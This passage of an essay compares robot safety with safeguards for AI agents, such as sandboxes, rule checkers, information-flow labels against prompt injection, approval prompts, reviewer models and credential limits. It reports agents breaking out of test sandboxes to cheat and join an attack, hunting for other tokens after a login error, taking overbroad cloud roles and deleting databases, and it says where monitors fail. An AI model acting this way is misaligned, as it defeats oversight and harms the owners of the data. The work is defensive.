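A faster rescue might have saved the operator in Michigan, because the robot held him for minutes before anybody went to look. The deletion at PocketOS finished before anybody could have reached a stop button, but it could be reversed because Railway had another copy.

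All three databases in these cases were recovered, each from a source that the agent couldn't reach, but other owners haven't recovered all their data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, some of which were demonstrations. Where the outcome was known, 23% involved a total loss of data and another 17% a partial loss. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 a developer's agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

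The biggest difference is that an agent can look for a way around an obstacle. The robot in Michigan repeated its program and never searched for a gap in the rail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to be isolated. Wang and colleagues summarize an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Some agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could contact agents in other sandboxes. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. With no human attacker directing them, 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

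### What incident collections can show

Nobody knows how often such accidents happen. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, which is about seven times as many per month. If agents were also doing seven times as much work, the risk per task would not have changed. Researchers have the same problem with robot deaths, but there a national census at least tries to record every fatal work injury. The owner of a deleted database can choose not to tell anyone.

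Publicity also distorts the collections. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalog 487 events and warn that safeguards which work seldom get reported. (Their employer sells security products for agents.) In their data, fully autonomous agents look far more dangerous than assistants, but most of the difference disappears once we leave out flaws that security researchers found and reported:

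| | Real harm, all records | Real harm, without researchers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Fully autonomous agents | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |

Researchers reported 76 of the 83 cases involving assistants, and in nearly all of those 76 nobody was harmed. The table therefore mostly reflects who was looking for problems and which problems they were looking for. The other seven cases are too few to show how dangerous assistants are.

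Collections also differ in what they count. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases and includes only those in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, which might exclude an honest mistake like the one at DataTalks.Club. *Owner-Harm* (2026) includes an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a refund against the airline's rules, while Wang and colleagues count only cases in which the agent acted through a tool.

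These choices change the conclusions. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 86% of the incidents with real harm had no attacker. In the registry's published counts, the corresponding figure for generative systems that acted themselves is 42% (34 of 81). The registry goes back to 2022, and Wang and colleagues put some attack campaigns in a separate group, but I don't expect those differences to explain the whole gap.

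 The safest conclusion is that accidents without an attacker are common in both collections, while their exact share is unknown.

Some entries are wrong. Of the 253 reports that Wang and colleagues checked, 76 needed corrections and two contradicted their own sources. One of the two was an October 2026 story, covered in Landymore (2026), *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, that an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss" after an AI-generated summary, although Replit's rollback had restored the data.

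A collection can still establish that a certain kind of accident happens, and engineers can use a detailed account to decide where to look for the next one. But the details are often missing. NIOSH's investigators measured the gaps around the Michigan robot to the inch, whereas all 487 records in the registry list the tools the agent could use as "unknown".

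## Which robot safeguards carry over to software agents?

Developers have built software versions of most robot safeguards. Some limit an agent regardless of what its model decides. Others require a person or another model to judge correctly each time, and measurements of how well these work are less reassuring.

### Fences and sandboxes

A sandbox is the closest thing to a fence for a software agent, since it limits what the agent can reach. Robot engineers already use software boundaries. OSHA lists both mechanical stops and limits in the robot's control system as ways to restrict an arm's range.

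Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer. Its sandbox lets the agent change files only in the folder it is working in and blocks network access by default (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar defaults for Codex.

The operating system enforces these limits. Suppose an agent tries to delete a file in the developer's photo folder, either with a plain delete command or with a script that does the same thing less obviously. Both have to go through the operating system, which blocks the deletion because the folder is outside the sandbox, so nobody has to work out what the script was for.

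Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* treats limits on file access and limits on network access as separate boundaries. An agent needs both because unrestricted network access would let it send out any file it can read, and even an offline agent could damage the rest of the computer if its file access were unrestricted.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. This shows that the sandbox is convenient, but not how much harm it prevents. The company has put more engineering effort into containment than into its other ways of limiting damage, and writes that containment is also where "many of the most surprising security failures have occurred."

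Some gaps in sandboxes are known. In one setup that Anthropic documents, the agent's file tools and its connections to other services run directly on the user's computer, outside the sandbox. This gap is a little like those in the safety rail at the die-casting plant in Michigan. Even in a complete sandbox, the agent can damage the project folder it is working on, and it can leak what it can read if the sandbox allows any outgoing network traffic.

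Once an agent is allowed to contact an outside service, the sandbox no longer limits what the agent does there. The service has to set those limits by giving the agent narrow permissions. At PocketOS, the deletion would have failed if the token the agent found had covered only web domains.

### Interlocks and rules

A program that checks each tool call and blocks any that break a rule is the counterpart of a gate interlock. In the experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira, such a program reduced leaks of personal data but did not reduce attempts to make forbidden calls.

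Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for writing these rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and what to do if the condition holds. One of their examples is for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the model proposes a transfer, AgentSpec holds the call and runs a short piece of code to check whether the recipient is a family member. If so, the transfer goes ahead; otherwise, the user has to approve it. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out another action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it choose again.

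The check is ordinary code, so the model can't get past it by arguing, but someone has to express each danger as a condition that code can test. For a household robot, the researchers wrote a rule against pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, which includes houseplants but not laptops. This rule covered 96 of their 250 hazardous household tasks.

AgentSpec's rules stopped all the hazardous household tasks, but they also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took less than three milliseconds on average, so they added almost no delay unless a person had to be involved.

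The researchers also gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the flaw the instructions called for. Excluding those categories raises the figure to 91%. Most of the remaining misses were in one category, programs that leak information through side effects such as timing.

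This result has two weaknesses. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested them on, so the rules might do worse on risks that nobody had described. Also, the person who decided what to do about each flagged program was one of the researchers, who examined it carefully, and an ordinary user might not.

The test also doesn't show whether the rules would have prevented the accidents in which agents deleted databases. The agent ran no code in response to any of the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so there was no code for the rules to block.

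Writing rules by hand takes work, so the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model write some. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs it hadn't seen. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in its examples, while others were too broad. One banned all pouring, which would block harmless tasks such as watering a houseplant.

### Separating instructions from data

A different kind of rule depends on where information came from, and its main purpose is to stop prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES that gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it.

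When the agent combines data, the stricter label wins. A text drawn from one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against rules. An action with real consequences must come from a trusted source, and private data may go only to people allowed to read it.

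The first rule causes a problem on its own. An agent that reads an untrusted email has an untrusted conversation from then on, so it can no longer send a message or make a payment, even if the email was harmless. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the main model. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest three emails, to be sent to a colleague:

1. The main model calls the email tool. Anyone can send an email, so FIDES labels the text untrusted, stores it, and gives the model only a placeholder name for it.
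2. The main model has a second model summarize whatever is behind the placeholder. The second model has no tools. FIDES stores its summary behind another placeholder.
3. The main model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name, which it got from the user, and the second placeholder.
4. FIDES sees that the choice of tool and recipient depended only on trusted text. It replaces the placeholder with the summary and lets the call go ahead.

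If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, only the second model reads it. That model might write a false or empty summary, but it cannot send anything.

Some tasks depend on what an email contains, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if someone has asked for one. For these, the second model can answer with just yes or no. An attacker could still influence that answer but can't fit instructions into it.

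Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with injection attacks. With no rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With the rules, none did, whether or not the agent used placeholders. The difference was in how much work the agent could still do. This table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

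| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

On average, the rules halved the number of tasks that an ordinary agent completed, and FIDES recovered about a fifth of the loss. Part of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o sometimes mixed up the placeholders. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

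Other failures occurred because the rules worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. The labels are the same whether the file contains a real bill or a fake one.

The perfect score against attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the test used it, but a company has to choose its labels before it knows where an attack will come from. The rules also treat the user's own instructions as safe, so an agent can misunderstand a trusted instruction and delete the wrong database even when every label is correct. Accidents without an attacker are common, so FIDES addresses only part of the problem.

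The share of tasks that agents complete also depends heavily on the rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used the same enforcement program to compare FIDES's rules with a rule about the origin of data. Agents completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES rules, 62.5% under the origin rule, and 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defense. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to an agent's command line, discusses a looser combination in which a call needs to pass only the trust rule or the privacy rule, not both. An agent could then send a private file to an outsider, but only if no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

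A company may not need to track all its data. One rule in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) requires every recipient, bank account or web address in a consequential tool call to appear in either the user's request or the organization's directory. This would catch a transfer to an attacker's account even if nobody had labeled the file that suggested it. But the paper tests the rule by replaying recorded attacks, whereas a live agent gets an error message when the rule blocks its call and might then find another way to the same goal.

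### Enabling devices and approval prompts

An approval prompt is the usual software counterpart of the enabling device, the switch that a robot programmer has to hold. The agent proposes a command, which doesn't run until the user clicks to allow it.

A robot's enabling switch and a software agent's approval prompt both require a person's permission. The switch relies on a reflex, so it works even if the programmer doesn't understand what went wrong. The prompt works only if the user reads the command and predicts its effects, and a user who isn't paying attention is likely to click "yes". A closer counterpart to the switch would be a permission that expired every few minutes unless the user renewed it, so that inattention would stop the agent.

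Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Many users also avoided the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Most of these rules approved any code in a language such as Python, which amounts to approving almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

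If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't affected by boredom, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each tester's coding task, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

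The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real developers. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was also promoting a product that does without the prompts, which could have biased the result. Still, the 13.6% figure would have to be very biased for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

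The product is auto mode, in which another model reviews the agent's actions. Reading and searching, which change nothing, need no review, and neither do edits within the project folder, which the developer can check later in the project's version history. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a command is safe.

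The review has two stages. The first is a quick check that blocks when in doubt, and it wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions. The model then checks the flagged actions again more slowly, which reduces false alarms to 0.4%. But the second check also lets through more of the actions that auto mode should stop. In a set of 52 real cases where Claude had done more than the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share after both stages could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

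In most of these misses, the reviewing model identified the danger but classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history, which the user probably didn't intend. A gate interlock doesn't have to interpret what a user meant, and it would be unacceptable if it failed to stop the robot one time in six.

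In the commissioned experiment, auto mode was much better than people at catching dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught six that it missed, so having both check every command would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

Results on harder cases vary. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, wrote artificial attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses, and Anthropic's improvements reduced the share that auto mode missed from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81%.

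Anthropic and OpenAI moved away from asking people about every action. Anthropic first added the sandbox, then auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

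OpenAI advises companies to rely on the sandbox boundary first. If too many routine actions need review, it recommends changing what the sandbox allows instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. This resembles the robot engineer's rule that physical safeguards come before procedures. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its own experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will do it well.

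### Slow motion and dry runs

Limiting a robot's speed while someone programs it gives people time to react and lets them see where the arm is going before it moves at full speed. Software agents need two safeguards to do the same: a speed limit and a way to preview their actions.

A limit on speed matters because harm can accumulate before anybody stops the agent. For an agent that deletes records one after another, a simple counterpart of the robot separation formula is:

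records lost = deletions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

Suppose someone takes 20 seconds to notice the problem and another 5 to stop the agent. At 50 deletions per second, the company loses 50 × 25 = 1,250 records, compared with 25 at one deletion per second.

The lower speed also delays work the company wants done. Deleting 100,000 expired records would take the agent 33 minutes at the higher speed and almost 28 hours at the lower one. A separate limit for each kind of action would be more practical, since reading records quickly does much less harm than deleting them quickly.

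The formula also shows that a speed limit helps little when nobody checks on the agent for hours. Some companies leave agents working overnight, and an agent making one deletion per second can remove 28,800 records in eight hours. A reliable automatic monitor that notices the deletions within a second would help far more than slowing the agent.

The formula also works only if each action does little damage. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database and its backups with one call. Limiting it to one call per hour would not have saved the data unless somebody had used the hour to review the next call before it ran.

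A dry run shows what an agent would do, without doing it. Terraform, the tool that deleted DataTalks.Club's website, can first list everything it would create, change or destroy. The list would presumably have included the live database, and Alexey Grigorev could have stopped before deleting it.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a series of commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something else, not because they saw a danger. But they evidently read the plans, and we can't assume that people still read permission requests after approving dozens of them.

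A dry run is safe only to the extent that it is separated from the real system. Replit reportedly lacked that separation, and at PocketOS it failed. A robot in teach mode, by contrast, moves slowly through the real cell, so the programmer can see a post it might hit.

### Lockout and withheld credentials

Lockout keeps a robot's power off during repairs. The equivalent for a software agent is withholding credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. Without them, the agent can't change anything on a service that requires a login, even if it gives convincing reasons for the change.

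The surest approach is never to give the agent the credential. A separate program outside the sandbox can hold it and make only the permitted requests. Nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox that never contained it, an advantage that Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, highlights in Anthropic's account of its sandboxes. The protection holds whether the danger comes from an attacker, the user or the model itself.

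The alternative is to revoke the credential when something goes wrong or the task is finished. This works only if the agent has no other credential. One incident in Anthropic's internal log began when an agent got a login error and searched settings files for other tokens. In another case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode blocked the request. An agent with that role could probably have issued itself new credentials after the original was revoked.

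Work an agent has already submitted can still do harm after a lockout, just as the energy stored in a robot's springs can. In a third incident, Claude had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. Revoking an agent's login may not cancel its queued jobs, so whoever locks the agent out also has to check for them.

I expect withholding credentials to work well because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the moment of the action. I base this on how the safeguard works and on individual accidents. None of the experiments described here measured how much harm revoking credentials prevents.

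### Force limits, caps and undo

The software equivalent of limiting a robot's force is to let an agent make mistakes but limit the damage each one can do. A company could cap the money an agent may spend in a day or the number of records it may delete in an hour, or require that every deletion be reversible for a while.

AgentSpec's rules can require the user to confirm any transaction above a set size. Such a rule might have prevented the mistaken cryptocurrency gift to a stranger, even without detecting the mix-up over units.

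But the limit has to cover the total as well as each transaction. An agent that may send $100 at a time without asking could send $10,000 in 100 payments. In the earlier illustration, a cap of 500 deletions limits the loss to 500 records even if nobody is watching, provided the cap takes effect at once. If the tool keeps deleting 50 records per second for five seconds after reaching the cap, the loss is 750 records.

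Choosing how many records an agent may delete is difficult because records aren't equally valuable. Deleting one row that contains a customer's only contract may be worse than deleting 10,000 rows of old web traffic. ISO has a table of force limits for parts of the body, but nobody has a similar table for a company's data.

Making actions reversible avoids some of this difficulty. Claude Code's auto mode relies on reversibility when it lets the agent edit project files without review. Before a command that could discard changes, it also checks which ones the developer has not yet saved to the project's history. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours. Anyone who notices a deletion in that time loses nothing permanently, so the difference between 25 seconds and 25 minutes matters much less.

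An undo feature can't reverse a leak once a stranger has read the file, and it may not cover every way an agent can delete data. Railway's deletion delay, for example, didn't apply to the route that PocketOS's agent used. The feature also needs to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete backups could delete them along with the original data.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

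A software agent, like a walking robot, may be unsafe to stop at an arbitrary moment. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database by copying each record and then deleting the original. Stopping it between the two steps leaves a duplicate, but if it deletes the original before writing the copy, the same stop loses the record.

Database engineers have a good solution to this, called a transaction. The program groups several changes together, and the database makes either all of them or none. If the agent stops halfway, the database undoes the unfinished group. This works well within one database, but it can't take back an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

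Many agents need an orderly way to stop that they can't ignore. In auto mode, a blocked agent may look for a safer way to do its job, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it has to wait for a person. If no person is available, the program shuts down. These limits keep the agent from trying forever to get around a block, but shutting down doesn't clean up half-finished work.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a more complete system on simulated robots. A separate program checked actions in advance, monitored the task as it ran, and could interrupt it, undo steps or hand control to a person. Over 1,000 trials, the system blocked 96.2% of unauthorized actions. Other systems that checked actions in advance blocked unauthorized actions equally well, but none detected problems that arose after a task had begun.

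Qin and colleagues' system detected 61.3% of those later violations. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and recovery succeeded in 90.7% of cases. These results come from simulated robots, not from agents working with databases and email, where some steps are easier to undo than a robot's and others cannot be undone.

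### Which safeguards carry over best?

This ranking depends mostly on whether a safeguard still works when the model is wrong and nobody is watching. It is partly a matter of judgment, because researchers have measured some safeguards much more thoroughly than others.

1. Sandboxes and narrow permissions carry over best. Like a fence, they limit what the agent can reach without anyone having to guess its intentions, and they cover honest mistakes as well as attacks. The difficulty is finding all the gaps.
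2. Withheld credentials are almost as good and even simpler. They rank second because an agent often needs some credential to do its job, and they can't protect the system that it opens.
3. Caps and undo help with mistakes that nobody predicted. They would rank higher if more actions were reversible and companies knew what limits to set.
4. Rules that check each tool call have the best experimental evidence, and they are as strict as an interlock once somebody has written them. But a gate has to detect only whether it is open. A rule has to capture what makes an action harmful, and a strict one can cost half of the agent's useful work.
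5. Dry runs are promising because people seem to read plans. They still depend on someone noticing the dangerous line, and on the agent then doing what the plan said.
6. Stopping is easy to build but often comes too late, as it did at PocketOS. It becomes much more useful in combination with transactions and speed limits.
7. Approval prompts carry over worst. They keep the enabling device's requirement for a person's consent but lose the reflex that made it work, and in the largest test people approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

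The order could change depending on the job. An agent that only drafts emails for one careful person may need little more than an approval prompt, since the person has to read each email anyway. A prompt is useless overnight for an agent working alone with access to a live database, because no one will be there to answer it until morning.

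## Where does the comparison with robots fail?

The dangers posed by agents differ from those posed by robots in several respects, and some of the differences are serious. Ranking software safeguards by how well they copy robot safeguards makes sense only if the dangers are roughly the same.

### Digital harm has no newton

Software has no equivalent of ISO's table of force limits for robots, which are given in newtons, and no single unit measures the harm from a lost contract, a leaked diagnosis and an insulting email. Without such a unit, a "force limit" for software may be only a metaphor.

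But the newton measures force, not harm, and it became useful for safety only after researchers had pressed on volunteers until it hurt. Software's actions can also be measured, for example in dollars, records or recipients. Stockbrokers, whose programs send orders to exchanges faster than anyone can read them, have worked with dollar limits for years.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the US market access rule in 2010 (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Brokers must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, individually or over a short period. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

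The rule didn't prevent a large loss at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On August 1, 2012, Knight's order router built up positions in 45 minutes that cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the router. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares already traded, and nobody retested the old code.

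In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old code. When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server started the old code, which no longer had a working count to make it stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Managers had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also capped the price of each order, but the cap didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started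 the old code on those servers too.

Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions, so the loss might have been about $140,000 if the limit had stopped the router at once, or $1.8 million if stopping had taken another ten seconds. These figures are rough, but even the higher one is less than half a percent of what Knight lost.

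The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Robot installers have to open the gates and block the sensors to see whether the robot stops. A similar test at Knight, using orders that exceeded the limit, would have shown that nothing blocked them. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that system without checking the others.

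Knight's loss is evidence against relying on limits that aren't connected to the trading system. It doesn't prove that connected limits work, although Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group.

Choosing a unit also doesn't determine the limit. SEC staff gave brokers no formula for setting one and left it to "reasonable business judgment", according to a 2014 legal summary on Mondaq. Money works well for trades because every trade has a price, but a hospital would need a different limit for leaks, such as the number of patients whose records an agent may send out in a day. Even that limit would count a leaked record of a broken wrist the same as a leaked HIV diagnosis.

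### Harmless steps can add up

The same software command can be harmless one day and harmful the next, because its effect depends on what has happened in between. By contrast, a robot that gently bumps somebody on Friday and again on Monday has done no more harm than two gentle bumps.

Suppose that an agent answers managers' questions about pay. It may report averages but not anyone's salary, and a rule blocks any query that covers fewer than five people. On Friday a manager asks for the average salary in a department of nine people, and the answer is $66,000. On Monday a tenth person joins. The manager asks exactly the same question, and the answer is $70,000. The manager can now work out what the new person earns:

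(10 × $70,000) − (9 × $66,000) = $106,000

The two calls are identical, and both comply with the rule. Neither answer reveals anybody's salary by itself, but the difference between the two answers does, so no limit or check applied to one call at a time will catch the leak.

This problem is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), noted that people might discover protected data through statistics they were allowed to see. One remedy is to record which people each answer covered and refuse any new query whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. But then an honest manager can't get Monday's average either, and the record is useless if Friday's figure is still in somebody's email.

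Knight's average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would have let nearly all of its trades through. This is why the market access rule requires limits on totals as well as on each order. A total is much easier to check than a combination of answers, because the program only has to add up the orders.

Narrow permissions are the best safeguard against commands that are safe in one place and disastrous in another. If an agent's login works only in a test copy of the database, nobody has to judge whether a deletion is safe. This method fails for an agent that handles pay, because the agent needs the same data for its job that it could leak.

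### Accidents and attacks

Robot engineers calculate how often a part will fail by chance. An attacker doesn't wait for chance. Suppose that a filter on an agent's incoming email misses one malicious message in 1,000. If ten such messages arrived at random each year, one would get through about once a century. An attacker who sends 1,000 different versions in an afternoon has a 63% chance that at least one gets through:

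1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The attacker can then send the successful version to every other company that uses the same filter. A failure rate measured on ordinary mail does very little to predict how often such an attack will succeed.

The objection is right about the numbers, but it doesn't apply to every safeguard. An agent whose login lacks delete permission can't delete anything, whether it was tricked or made a mistake. Accidents without an attacker also remain a large part of the problem.

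Robots now face attackers too. Perlo and colleagues point out that robots controlled by language models inherit those models' weakness to manipulative prompts. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) cites a warning that attackers can now cause physical harm without physical access to a machine, sometimes by breaking into just one point on its network. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity for this reason, though it didn't give engineers a failure rate for attacks.

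Computer security instead measures how much work an attacker has to do. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million per second would need less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on the attacker. They add that for many safeguards nobody can estimate the work reliably, because the attacker's best option is to search for a mistake in the design.

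### An agent has no arm's length

An engineer can work out how far a robot arm reaches before anyone switches it on, but an AI agent can become able to do more while it works. It may find a password in a file, as PocketOS's agent found a token, or get help from another agent.

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a certain file. Checking O'Hara's own permission isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the list of people who have permission, or change who may change that list. Likewise, an agent that isn't permitted to delete a company's backups may be able to edit the settings that protect them, which puts the backups within its reach even though they appear on no list of its permissions.

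In one way, though, software is easier to confine than a robot arm. The arm's reach is built in, whereas an agent starts with no access to anything and gets only what people or other programs give it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default and checking every request. A system built this way has a boundary that people can write down and test. Most companies' systems weren't built this way, so the boundary exists but takes a lot of work to find.

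An agent can ask a person to do something it can't do itself, and no permission list limits what that person does. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* observes that an AI system without a body often has to persuade somebody to act for it. It describes a pending lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck.

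### When the action is speech

Much of what an office agent does is writing, and limiting who receives its emails doesn't make them true or polite. Code is even harder to make safe with such limits, because it may not run until long after the agent has finished, and may then run with someone else's permissions.

Knight's old code illustrates this, although people wrote it. The 2005 change removed the only thing that would have stopped the code from trading, but the change had no effect for seven years. A safeguard that checked only the change's immediate effect would have detected nothing wrong.

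For code, the best reply is to require different permissions for writing it and for putting it into service. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this arrangement, with two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat the protection. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. Reviewers can be careless too, as the experiments with approval prompts showed, but a reviewer at Knight would only have had to check whether all eight servers had the new code.

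The reply is weaker for emails. A limit of 20 outside emails an hour prevents an agent from sending the same false claim to 10,000 customers, but not from sending it to one, and one may be enough to lose a lawsuit. Agents still need the methods developed for chatbots, which judge the words. A company that replaced its content filters with limits on tool calls would make the opposite of the original mistake, by controlling what its agents do but not what they say.

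### Is computer security the better ancestor?

Several of these replies come from a paper on computer security, which suggests a more basic objection, that the comparison with robots may be a distraction. Agents are programs, and computer scientists were working out how to limit programs before most factories had robots.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles 11 years before the first American robot standard. The best known is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the access needed for the job. They wrote that its main purpose is to limit the damage from "an accident or error", so it wasn't just a defense against spies. At PocketOS, a token gave too much access, and least privilege fits that failure more closely than the idea of a fence around a robot does.

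Many of their principles have close relatives in robot safety:

| Security principle | What it means | Similar robot practice |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give only the access the job needs | Mechanical stops that restrict the arm's range |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless someone has allowed it | An enabling device, without which the arm can't move |
| Complete mediation | Check every request | An interlock on every gate |
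| Separation of privilege | Require two keys | A restart that needs a closed gate and a switch outside the fence |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple | A safety controller separate from the work program |

The security version usually fits an agent better because engineers don't have to adapt it. If they could learn from only one of the two fields when deciding what an agent may access, they should choose security.

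But security is mainly about unauthorized actions, and many agent accidents involve authorized ones. Alexey Grigorev had let his agent run the tool that deleted his website, and Knight's router was supposed to send orders. Saltzer and Schroeder deliberately defined protection to exclude features useful only for preventing mistakes. They also warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms could produce "false confidence in the system as a whole".

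Robot engineers start with the injury and work back to its causes, whether or not anyone broke a rule. They ask how long the machine takes to stop, what state it should stop in, how often the stop will fail, and who will be nearby during repairs. Those questions would have been useful at Knight Capital, where the SEC found no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Least privilege wouldn't have helped much, because the router needed permission to send orders to do its job.

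### Robots that have to understand a kitchen

So far the comparison has been with a robot in a factory cell, where little changes. A robot in a home has many of the same difficulties as a software agent. It could hand a peanut to someone with an allergy while staying within every force limit in the ISO tables.

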